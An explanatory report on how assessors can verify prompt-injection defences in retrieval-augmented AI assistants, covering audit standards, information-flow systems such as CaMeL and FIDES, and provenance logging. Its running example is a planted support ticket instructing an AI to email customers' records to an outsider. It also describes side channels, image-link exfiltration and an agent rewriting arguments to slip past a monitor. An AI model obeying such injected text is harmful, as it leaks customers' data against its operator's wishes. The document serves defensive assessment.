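# Evidence that retrieval-augmented AI systems resist injected instructions: provenance records, tool permission logs and policy-enforcement tests

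## How retrieved text becomes an instruction, and what an assessor must establish

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents before a language model answers and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. Companies use the technique because a model's training data stops at some date and usually leaves out their own files. A bank's assistant can then quote this week's fees, and a shop's support desk can look up how a colleague settled the same complaint last year. Any application that works this way is a retrieval-augmented system, whether it only writes answers or also takes actions.

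Retrieval creates a security weakness because anyone who can write to the document store can put text, including instructions, in front of the model. An injected instruction is text in retrieved content meant to make the model do something that neither its user nor its operator asked for. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Operators respond with injection controls, such as filters, permission checks and labels that mark which data may influence actions. An assessor, who may be an outside auditor, a customer's security reviewer or a member of the company's own risk team, has to judge whether those controls work.

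### From stored document to model input

In a hypothetical case, an online shop gives its support staff a helpdesk assistant that can search old support tickets, which customers wrote, and an internal wiki, which employees write. The assistant can also draft replies, send email and issue refunds. A stranger files a ticket that opens with a complaint about a late refund. Further down, the stranger instructs any AI system handling refund questions to look up recent tickets, collect the customers' names, addresses and orders, and email them to an outside address.

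The ticket reaches the model in stages. At ingestion, a program copies it from the ticketing system into the document store and splits the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because the model's input has limited room and short passages match a question more precisely. A second, smaller model then computes an embedding for each passage, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The index stores these lists alongside the passages.

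Weeks later an employee asks the assistant what to do about a refund that has not arrived. The system computes an embedding *q* for the question and compares it with the embedding *p* of each stored passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The system keeps the highest-scoring passages, say five, and combines them with the employee's question and the shop's own instructions to form the model's input. The model then produces either an answer or a request to use a tool.

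That formula does not measure who wrote a passage. A stranger's ticket scores high if it is worded like a common question. If the stranger repeats the refund wording next to the injected instruction, the passage containing that instruction is likely to be retrieved after the ticket is split. Unless the ingestion program copies the source along with every passage, the stranger's text looks much like a wiki page in the model's input.

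### One stream of text

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes what the model receives as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). No part of the sequence is reserved for instructions. Developers can put markers around the retrieved passages and add a sentence telling the model to treat the marked text as reference material. But the markers and the sentence are tokens too, and how much they influence the model depends on what it learned in training.

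Databases once had the same problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form, careless code pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command's structure before inserting the user's text, so that the database can treat the text only as a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain why this solution does not carry over to language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further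 training reliably produced one.

Training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions. In April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, a training method that teaches a model to give most weight to the developer's rules, less to the user's requests and least to text from anyone else. Rijo objects that "Ranking is a preference, not a partition". On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of that year, existing attacks still succeeded at rates of 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected. Those rates are no guide to a 2026 model. Narisetty and colleagues' more lasting point is that no amount of training or filtering inside the model can guarantee a refusal, though they do not claim that such defences always fail. A vendor who reports a low failure rate is therefore reporting how often particular attacks succeeded,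 and the assessor has to ask which attacks were tested.

The attack first became known in a simpler form, direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions to the model. The security firm Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, by Rijo's account, and the independent researcher Simon Willison named the attack prompt injection that September. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that instructions in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never interacted with. This is indirect injection, the form in the kettle ticket example. By June 2025 there was a well-known case of it in a commercial product, the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

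Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines as getting a model to break its safety policies. The kettle ticket need not contain a request that a safety policy forbids in general. Searching tickets and sending email are the assistant's job, so a model that dependably refuses dangerous requests may still comply with the ticket's instructions.

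The request is illegitimate because of where it came from. A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that the operator vouches for from the parts that outsiders can influence. Narisetty and colleagues put the operator's instructions and the user's own request on the trusted side, and retrieved documents, web pages, emails, tool results and stored memory on the other. On that reading, the wiki is as untrusted as the tickets, even though the shop's employees write it. Staff often paste text from suppliers and customers into wikis, and into their questions as well. Narisetty and colleagues concede that this can make it unsafe to trust the user's input.

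### From a bad answer to a bad action

If the assistant could only write text for an employee to read, the planted ticket would mostly produce a strange answer. With tools, the model can issue a tool call, which is a request to run a function with named arguments. Here the function sends an email, and the arguments are the recipient, subject and body. Ordinary software carries out the request using the shop's own mail account, so the email goes out with the shop's authority even though the stranger has no login there. Narisetty and colleagues write that injection in an agent with tools is "an authorization problem, not a content problem". Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly note that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

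In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that makes data theft possible: a system can reach private data, reads text that strangers may have written, and can send information out. The helpdesk assistant has all three. Removing its email tool would still leave a less obvious route that Rijo describes, in which the model writes a link to an image and puts the stolen data in the image's web address. The program that displays the text then fetches the image, which sends the data to the attacker's server. A drafted reply could contain such a link, so an assessor who asks only for the list of tools will miss this route.

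Many designers now put a policy check between the model's request for a tool call and its execution. The check is software outside the model that allows or denies each call under written rules. Suppose the shop has one, and its rule is that the assistant may email only the customer whose ticket the employee has open. An email to the outside address in the kettle ticket would break this rule, so the check should block it. The shop's security manager shows the assessor the rule and explains it clearly.

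### What the assessor has to establish

The assessor now knows that someone wrote a sensible rule, but still has to establish whether it stops the email. Auditors have standard terms for this difference. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2024), which the US Government Accountability Office publishes for audits of computer systems, defines design as whether a control can achieve its objective, and implementation as whether the control exists and is in operation. Operating effectiveness covers whether the control was applied at the relevant times during the audit period, how consistently, and by whom or by what means.

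The shop's rule could fail on any of these counts:

- In design, it might restrict the main recipient of an email and overlook the copy field. The check would then work exactly as written while the customer records left by copy.
- In implementation, the rule might sit in a policy file that the developers never connected to the live system.
- In operation, an engineer might have switched the check off for nine days in March to clear a backlog.

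An assessor needs to evaluate a control's design before its operation. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* points out that a badly designed control cannot operate effectively, so a year of clean logs from the rule with the missing copy field proves very little. Design evidence, such as architecture documents, rules and configurations, helps establish whether the control could work, while operating evidence helps establish whether it did work over a period.

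NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022), the control assessment guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offers three methods for gathering either kind of evidence: examine, interview and test. NIST defines examining as inspecting, reviewing or analysing an object, which at the shop would include the policy file, the email tool's configuration and the log of past checks. Interviewing means holding discussions with people, such as the engineer who can change the rule and the manager who approves exceptions. NIST defines testing as exercising an object under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. At the shop, the assessor could file a harmless copy of the kettle ticket, with an address the assessor owns, and watch what happens.

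*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a related guide, shows how the methods combine to assess a requirement that only certain staff hold privileged accounts. The assessor can examine the written policy, the list of accounts and the audit records, interview the administrators, and test the mechanism that enforces the limit. Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the latter also covers cases where the assessor could not get enough information to decide. This strictness is useful for injection controls. If the shop kept no log of its policy checks in March, the missing log counts against the claim, even though nobody can point to a leak.

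*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, ranks tests of controls from weakest to strongest evidence: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again independently. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The standard concerns financial reporting, so it applies here only by analogy, but the ranking carries over well. The security manager's explanation is evidence from inquiry, and resubmitting a forbidden email request to the policy check is close to re-performance.

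The analogy is also weak for occasional failures. PCAOB rules allow a control to count as effective even if it sometimes deviates. That is reasonable when a clerk occasionally forgets a signature, but someone attacking the shop can file a hundred tickets and needs only one to get through. An exception that looks negligible in a sample may be the one the attacker finds, so an assessor should learn the reason for every deviation before accepting a low deviation rate.

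### Evidence for a date and evidence for a period

Buyers of software services most often meet the distinction between design and operation in SOC 2 reports, where an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. A Type 1 report describes the controls as of a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022). *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* explains that a Type 2 report contains the accountant's opinion on both design and operation throughout that period, along with the tests and their results. A Type 1 report dated in February could give the shop's email rule a clean opinion, but only a Type 2 report could cover the nine days in March.

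Whether the accountant would find them depends on the sample. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of an auditor who picks some of the employees who left during the period and confirms that each lost access. The accountant might pick forty emails that the assistant sent and look for a policy check matching each one. If none of the forty was sent during those nine days, the accountant would miss the gap. Comparing every sent email with the logged checks would reveal it, and need not cost much more because both lists are digital.

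If nobody planted a ticket during those months, even a complete match shows only that the check ran on ordinary email, not how it would have handled an attack. The evidence can also become outdated when the software changes. PCAOB auditors who test a control partway through the year have to consider what has changed since. For the assistant, such changes would include a new model, a new tool or a newly connected document collection.

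A SOC 2 opinion also concerns the controls listed in the provider's own description, so a buyer should check that the description names injection controls before relying on the report. The report's reliability depends on the accountant's work too. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the standards for these reports, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC compliance services. Assurance products for AI are newer. In October 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on one for AI systems and agents.

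### The kinds of evidence

Ross and Pillitteri define an assurance case as a body of evidence organised into an argument for a claim. For the helpdesk, the claim might be that no text in a ticket or a wiki page can cause the assistant to send customer records outside the shop. An assessor can use several kinds of evidence to evaluate this claim, each to answer a different question.

- Arguments from design: could any retrieved text, however cleverly worded, bring about the forbidden action?
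- Retrieval provenance records: which passages reached the model in a given run, and where did they come from?
- Tool permission logs: which actions did the model request, and what did the policy check decide about each?
- Policy-enforcement tests: does the check refuse what its rules forbid, on every path to the tool?
- Attack trials: how often do injection attempts succeed, including those by attackers who know the defence?
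- Incident records: when an attack got through a real system, what failed, and which records revealed it?

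## What a system's design can guarantee

An assessor can sometimes answer the design question before anyone attacks the system. If the helpdesk assistant had no tool that could write to an outside address, no ticket could make it send an email there, whatever the stranger wrote and whichever model the shop had installed. Because this argument depends only on how the system's parts connect, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no trial can do. But it holds only if its assumptions are true, so most of the assessor's work is finding out what they are and whether the shop's system meets them.

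### The reference monitor and Biba's rule

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempted access with a policy before allowing it. Anderson required that the system always invoke the monitor, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to verify. Narisetty and colleagues use these requirements as a checklist for agents. The shop's policy check is a monitor in this sense.

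The check guards the email tool, but a check that "always" applies must cover every route by which data can leave. If the refund tool also mails a receipt to an address that the model supplies, data can leave that way. The image link in a drafted reply is worse, because it leaks data without any tool call. Tampering can be just as indirect. The check needs the customer's address to apply the shop's rule, and if it reads that address from the text of the ticket, the stranger controls part of the policy. Size matters too, because one engineer can read forty lines of rules in an afternoon and work out what they permit, which nobody can do with a language model that decides whether an email looks safe.

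A monitor that meets all three requirements still enforces only the rule it has. If the employee opens the stranger's own ticket, the stranger is now the customer, so the rule permits an email to the stranger's address. The rule doesn't limit what the email contains, so the monitor can approve an email that includes the other customers' records.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model restricts a program according to what it has read. As Narisetty and colleagues apply it to agents, reading untrusted data lowers the language model's integrity level to that of the data, after which it may not authorise a high-integrity action. The assistant would start at the level of the employee's question. Once it retrieved a passage from a ticket, its level would drop and it could no longer send email or issue refunds. This would stop every variant of the planted ticket, including the one the employee opens.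 It would also stop most of the assistant's useful work, because the shop bought it to read tickets and then act on them.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured that loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack software. An ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without enforcement and 20.0% with rules of this kind switched on. Much of the recent design work aims to let agents complete more of these tasks while the rules are enforced.

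### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the model write its plan before anything untrusted reaches it. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find out how colleagues settled earlier complaints about late refunds and to email a summary to the customer on the open ticket. The system then works in four steps:

1. A privileged model, which sees the employee's request and none of the tickets, writes a short program: search the tickets, summarise the results, look up the customer's address, send the email.
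2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where a step requires reading untrusted text, such as the summary, a second, quarantined model without tools does the reading and hands back a value.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and its permitted readers, and carries the tags along when one value goes into another.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with the policy.

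Although the stranger's ticket can distort the summary, it cannot add a search for customer records, because the program was complete before any model read the ticket. This guarantee holds even if the quarantined model fully follows the injected instruction.

The guarantee doesn't cover two kinds of harm. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks whose only effect is misleading text, so a false summary can still reach the customer. Narisetty and colleagues report that Debenedetti's team also demonstrated working side channels against its own system. In one, the attacker makes the program halt with an error only if a private value has some property, so anyone who can see whether the next step ran learns something about that value.

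Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, against 84% for the undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) got less favourable results in *ToolFence*, where they ran CaMeL on Alibaba's Qwen3-max. It completed 43.1% of tasks when nobody was attacking, against 66.3% without a defence, and took almost thirteen times as long on the subset they timed. They were promoting a rival system, and they used one model for both of CaMeL's roles. Still, a loss of seven percentage points with one model and twenty-three with another suggests that buyers should measure the loss on the model they will use.

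Part of the loss comes from tasks that can't be fully planned in advance. "Do whatever the customer asks in this ticket" is a reasonable instruction from a busy employee, but it requires the system to base its plan on untrusted text. CaMeL asks the user to approve the action in such cases. Narisetty and colleagues object that an attacker can deceive the user, and that users who see many approval prompts may click through them without reading.

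### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. FIDES and CaMeL both follow Simon Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). In FIDES, however, the model can keep planning as results arrive, and its security depends on labels.

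Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

(*i*₁, *S*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *S*₂) = (U if *i*₁ or *i*₂ is U, otherwise T; *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂)

If Ana and the staff may read Ana's order, and Ben and the staff may read Ben's, then only the staff may read a list containing both.

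Software outside the model checks two policies before each tool call. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to go out only if everyone who will receive it belongs to the set *S* of permitted readers. This second policy blocks an email that the shop's own rule would allow. The stranger is not a permitted reader of other people's orders, so the email fails the check even when the stranger's ticket is on the screen. On its own, the confidentiality policy only limits the damage, because an injected instruction could still make the assistant send Ana a rude email about her own order. Costa and colleagues therefore pair it with the integrity policy.

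Those policies cause the collapse on the Slack tasks when they are applied to an ordinary agent. FIDES reduces the collapse by storing an untrusted tool result in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer to "is this ticket a refund request?" gives the stranger who wrote the ticket one bit of influence, which the operator may decide to accept. Costa and colleagues left the fixed-format answers out of their benchmark runs, so the case for that feature rests only on its design.

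| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack, GPT-4o | Ordinary agent, no enforcement | Ordinary agent, labels enforced | FIDES, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because many of its tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, and GPT-4o's trouble with variables lowered the score there more than the labels did. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, FIDES reached 68% on travel. Other failures would remain even with a perfect model, because several banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, and a design that blocks injection has to block those too.

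What Costa and colleagues prove for their labelled agent loop is a property called explicit secrecy. Take two data stores *d*₁ and *d*₂ that differ only in their secret contents, and let *g* be the combined effect of the steps the agent took. Then

if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

where =ₗ means that the public parts are identical. Secret data therefore never flows directly into a public place. An observer may still learn something from which steps the agent chose, as with CaMeL's side channels. A stricter property, non-interference, would rule that out, but Costa and colleagues judge it too restrictive: an agent that had read anything secret could hardly call a tool with public effects again. They also assume that user messages, system messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the shop's employee pastes a supplier's email into the question, the proof no longer applies.

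### Progent: rules about calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks tool calls against a list of rules, without tracking where data came from. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow an email if the recipient is the customer on the open ticket, and another might forbid refunds above fifty pounds. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. The shop's existing check is a small, hand-written version of the same idea.

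Few operators could write rules by hand for every request an employee might make, so Progent has a language model draft the policy from the request and propose changes as results come in. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this dependence, on the ground that a hostile tool result could lead the model to relax the policy. The current version of Shi and colleagues' paper answers with a solver, a program that decides logical questions mechanically. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. When the model proposes a new policy *P*′, the solver checks whether

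*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but somebody has to approve any other change. Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, which means that without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

The guarantee depends on who approves expansions of the policy. Operators can set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, and Shi and colleagues used that setting in their main tests to simulate a careless user. Attack success stayed low, but the solver blocks nothing under that setting, so the proof does not explain the result. Confinement also does not show that the first policy was tight. A rule that fixes the recipient but accepts any message body would let the stranger's own ticket work, as it does against the shop's rule, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The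 tools Progent covers also depend on how it is installed. It can run as a proxy, which leaves the agent's code unchanged but misses tools built into the agent, or as a library inside the agent, which can cover them.

### Who assigns the labels

CaMeL and FIDES apply their labels correctly, but neither can verify that the labels are accurate. Label assignment belongs to the trusted base, the part of a system whose failure undoes the guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues found label assignment under-specified in every system they surveyed and expect it to be where deployments fail.

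Deciding which data is untrusted is easier in a benchmark than in a real deployment. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it. The shop has no list of targeted fields, so it has to guess which ones a stranger can reach. The body of a ticket is obvious, but the customer's display name, the file name of an attachment and the subject line that the wiki imports from a supplier's email are easier to overlook.

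When somebody forgets to label a field, the result depends on whether the system trusts unlabelled data by default. If it does, it trusts the planted ticket as much as the shop's own instructions, and the integrity check passes the resulting email without an error or warning. If it doesn't, the assistant refuses legitimate work until somebody notices and adds the label.

Microsoft now ships FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, but its accounts of the default label for tools conflict. In the Microsoft blog post *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026), two employees write that a tool the developer forgets to label "is treated as trusted/public". Microsoft's documentation gives the default for such a tool's output as untrusted and public, although an individual content item without a label counts as trusted. The difference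 may reflect a change between versions, so an assessor has to check the installed version and its configuration.

Even the stricter default does not protect confidentiality, because it treats unlabeled data as "public", the permissive value. If the shop forgot to label the tool that fetches customer records, the confidentiality check would allow those records to be sent to anyone.

The blog post's description of its sample policy also differs from the code. Microsoft says the sample agent refuses to post a comment while any untrusted content is in scope. However, the code gives the comment tool a confidentiality limit but no integrity restriction, and applies the explicit ban on untrusted content to the tool that writes files. An assessor who relied on the description would wrongly conclude that the comment tool's declaration includes that ban.

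### Text that passes through the model

Narisetty and colleagues doubt that an operator can add source tracking to an existing agent by watching what goes into and comes out of its tools, without access to the model's internals. The operator would see the agent receive a ticket and, some steps later, issue an email request containing an address, but couldn't tell from the address whether the model took it from the employee's question, the ticket or both.

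The watcher can search the ticket for the same string, but it can miss text that the model has translated, abbreviated or reassembled. Sometimes there is no string to find. If the stranger's text in the ticket leads the model to look up Ben's order instead of Ana's, the order number still comes from the shop's own database, and the stranger has influenced only which order the model chose. Costa and colleagues therefore treat everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. This rule is sound, but it is the main reason the ordinary agent could no longer complete so many tasks.

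In ToolFence, Li and colleagues describe a monitor that requires each sensitive argument to be either the exact value in the user's request or a value from a named field in a named tool's output. The monitor blocks a payment to an account mentioned in some other message, even if the tool and the amount are as expected. It does not control why the model picks a particular permitted value, and if an attacker can write to the named field, the attacker's value passes.

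Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried the string search in *AGATE*. Their software checks separately whether anyone with authority permitted an action and whether the data in it may go where it is being sent. Permission can come only from the operator's declarations or from an approval event that the host program itself reports. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments and by default expires after thirty minutes or three uses. In one scenario, an attacker-controlled memory file claimed that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools declared in advance, the authority check denied the refund because text in a file cannot create an approval. If the operator had declared the refund tool as generally allowed, that check would have passed, and only the data check could have stopped the refund.

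The data check looks for twelve-character fragments of registered text in the arguments of later calls. In a mailbox-cleaning scenario, it denied a deletion request, but the agent rewrote the arguments and the next request got through. The check also denied calls in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Zhang and colleagues designed a step that undoes common encodings before matching, but the checks they evaluated did not include it, so an assessor should not credit those results to the full design. Protection also varied across the three host programs, even with the same decision logic. On one they could block a call, while on another, OpenCode, the part they tested only recorded what it found.

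In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that such a check should require the user or the operator to authorise the operation and its target, while outside text may supply the remaining arguments. An invoice may therefore set the amount of a payment but not its recipient. Their controller, however, does not apply this rule. It is a neural network with 17.4 million trainable parameters that estimates whether the proposed action or an alternative would turn out better, and Yan and colleagues fitted it separately to each benchmark. It scored well, but nobody can establish from its weights that a class of action is impossible, and Yan and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to it. An assessor could use the rule in a policy and should treat the controller's scores as trial results.

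### The documents to examine

A vendor who argues from design has made claims about particular files and settings, and the assessor should ask to see them.

The first piece of evidence is the policy file, with its version, effective date and the names of those who can change it. Where a model drafts the policy for each request, as in Progent, the equivalent evidence is the operator's fixed rules, the instructions to the drafting model, the approval setting and a sample of the policies it produced. The settings around the policy matter as much as its text. For example, Microsoft's version of FIDES has a dry-run mode that labels data but blocks nothing, and another setting that requests human approval instead of refusing. Tests are needed to check whether the running code follows the policy file.

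The rules for assigning labels should cover every source the assistant reads, including the employee's own question, and state the default integrity and confidentiality labels for unlabelled data. They should also list every way untrusted data can become trusted, such as a yes-or-no answer that the policy accepts or an employee's click on an approval prompt. Reviewers can later use stored source records to check whether the labels were accurate.

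The list of tools should include every function the model can call, including built-in ones, and every way text can leave the system without a call, such as displaying a drafted reply. Each entry should name the arguments that set a destination and state whether the check can block the call or only record it. Microsoft suggests assuming that an attacker can use injection to do anything the agent can do for its user. Under that assumption, the planted ticket could trigger any action on the list. The assessor should take the list from the running configuration, because an architecture diagram will not show tools connected after it was drawn.

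## Retrieval provenance records

A provenance record shows where a piece of retrieved content came from, how it entered the system and which run used it. An assessor can learn from the shop's labelling rules how the system should treat a ticket, but needs provenance records to find out what it retrieved in a given run. With good records, a reviewer can trace a strange email that the assistant sent in March back to a ticket that a stranger filed in February.

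### A record for the planted ticket

Software can capture the details at three points: when it copies a ticket into the document store, when a search finds one of the ticket's passages, and when it assembles the model's input. For the planted ticket, the shop's record might look like this:

| Stage | Field | Entry | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Source | Ticketing system, ticket 48213, message body | Which channel let the text in |
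| Ingestion | Account | Customer account 90417, opened the same day, email address unverified | Who filed it, and what else that account filed |
| Ingestion | Time | 12 February 2026, 09:14 | How long the text sat in the store |
| Ingestion | Content hash | Value beginning 7c1e | Whether anyone has changed the text since |
| Ingestion | Passage identifier | 48213-2, characters 1,140 to 2,310 of the ticket | Which other runs found the same passage |
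| Ingestion | Trust label | Untrusted, under the rule "ticket body" | Whether the labelling rule worked |
| Retrieval | Run and query | Run 5520, 11 March 2026, 14:02: "What do I do about a refund that hasn't arrived?" | What the employee asked |
| Retrieval | Index version | Build of 10 March | How to repeat the search |
| Retrieval | Rank and score | Second of five, similarity 0.83 | Why the system picked the passage |
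| Retrieval | User's access rights | Support group, may read all tickets | Whether the employee was entitled to see it |
| Model input | Position | Characters 6,204 to 7,374 | What stood before and after it |
| Model input | Exact text | Stored in full | What the model received |

The hash is a short value computed from the text. Changing a single character produces a different value, so a reviewer can recompute the hash and see whether the passage still matches. The check fails if someone who edits the passage can also replace the stored hash, so the shop should keep the hash in a log that the editor cannot write to.

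A provenance record needs the index version as well as the passage identifier to show which text was retrieved. If the shop rebuilds its index and splits tickets at different points, passage 48213-2 may contain the complaint instead of the injected instruction. The record should also include the access rights in force at the time of the search, because they can change later. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that a user may retrieve documents they should not see even when the model is safe, and a list of current permissions would not show that this had happened.

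The exact text matters most after an incident. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a tracing system called RAGCharacter that logs the ranked search results, the passages that went into the model's input, the position of each passage, and the complete input and output. Investigators can then run the model again on the same input. If the shop stores only a ticket number, they have to fetch the current version of the ticket, which the stranger may have edited or an employee may have deleted. But a log with the full text also holds customers' names and orders, so it needs its own protection.

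Injected text can also persist after the assistant has handled the ticket. Suppose the assistant keeps notes between sessions and, after reading the planted passage, saves one that begins "For refund questions, collect recent customers' details". The assistant is now the note's author, so a careless labelling rule would mark the note as trusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, recommends that every such note include its source, time, author, supporting evidence and the operation that produced it. A reviewer could then trace the note back to ticket 48213.

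### Genuine sources can carry injected instructions

RAND's guide page *Data Provenance* lists hashes, digital signatures and certificates among the ways to check that a document is authentic and unaltered. The signer produces a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the text and that it has not changed since. If the shop's ticketing system signed every ticket on arrival, the planted ticket would pass the check, because it is a real ticket from a real account and contains exactly what the stranger wrote.

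*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar case in academic publishing, where the newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, in white or tiny text, asking AI reviewers for a positive review. The papers and affiliations were genuine. RAND mentions institutional affiliation as one signal for scoring how far to trust a source, and a filter that relied on it could have rated these papers highly.

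Signatures help against a different attacker, one who gains access to the index and alters a passage after ingestion. They don't establish whether a passage should be allowed to influence an action, which depends on who was able to write it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list tickets, emails, PDFs and code repositories among the channels an outside attacker may control. A signed wiki page can also mislead if an employee pasted a supplier's text into it, because the signature covers the whole page and the record attributes the supplier's words to the employee. The shop should therefore record the origin of pasted or imported parts wherever its software can detect them.

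### What vendors and standard formats provide

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compared the May 2026 documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four offer retrieval features that return sources. Bedrock's, for example, returns a web address for each document along with the retrieved content. But the paper found that none of the four cryptographically binds retrieved text to its source, and that their citations are attributions written by the model. Anthropic and Google already use cryptography in production to sign some of the reasoning that their models carry from one call to the next, but they have not applied it to retrieved documents.

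Ansari rated retrieval logging as ready to deploy, then judged how well it would work against twelve combinations of attacker skill and role. It was adequate against none, partly adequate against four and inadequate against two, and the other six did not apply. The readiness rating alone would give a buyer too favourable an impression.

A logging feature may also be available but switched off. Google always keeps a log of administrative activity, but customers have to enable its log of data access separately. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can have their content excluded. These general request logs can't replace a list of the passages a search returned. They may also expire too soon. If the shop first hears of the March email in May, OpenAI's default copy will be gone. An assessor should ask for the logging configuration in force during the period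 and for a complete record from one ordinary run.

The shop can keep its own records in either of two open formats. OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, represents a run as a trace made up of spans, each covering one operation. The search would be one span, the model's response another and the email a third, so a reviewer can see their order and timing. OpenTelemetry's conventions also set common names for the details attached to a span, so different monitoring tools can read them. The assessor should open a retrieval span and compare its details with the fields in the table above, because a span can record accurate timings but omit the passage's text.

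W3C PROV, from the web's standards body, describes lineage instead of timing. It links entities, such as documents, to the activities that use or produce them and the agents responsible. In these terms, the passage derives from ticket 48213, account 90417 is responsible for the ticket, and run 5520 used the passage and generated the email. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that PROV has no relation for one text supporting or contradicting another. Its "used" relation also doesn't show whether a passage affected the output, since run 5520 used all five passages it retrieved, including any that made no difference to the email.

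### Retrieved, shown, cited and influential

A reviewer looking at run 5520 can easily confuse four facts about a passage:

- **Retrieved:** the search returned it.
- **Shown:** the system put it into the model's input. A search may return twenty passages when there is room for only five.
- **Cited:** the model named it as a source.
- **Influential:** without it, the result would have been different or less likely.

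Suppose the search returned the planted passage and the system showed it to the model. Suppose the model then emailed customer records to the stranger, following the instruction in the ticket, but cited only the wiki's refund page in its draft reply. A reviewer who followed the citation would find an accurate wiki page and no sign of the attack. An attacker can arrange this deliberately, because injected instructions can make a model cite the wrong texts, as the AttnTrace paper notes.

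The survey's distinction between support and influence explains what went wrong. A passage supports a claim or an action if its content gives a good reason for it, which a reader can judge by comparing the two. A passage influences a claim or an action if the result would have been different without it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false memory that causes an action while supporting nothing, and the planted ticket did the same. The wiki page supports the drafted reply but may have had no effect on the email.

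Reviewers also need different methods to establish each fact. The software around the model can directly log that it fetched a passage and passed it on. The model's citations and explanations of its reasoning are only self-reports. Reviewers have to infer influence, either by rerunning the model with something changed or by tracking the flow of data, as FIDES does. More detailed logging does not help with this. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and a consistent procedure for people to judge support.

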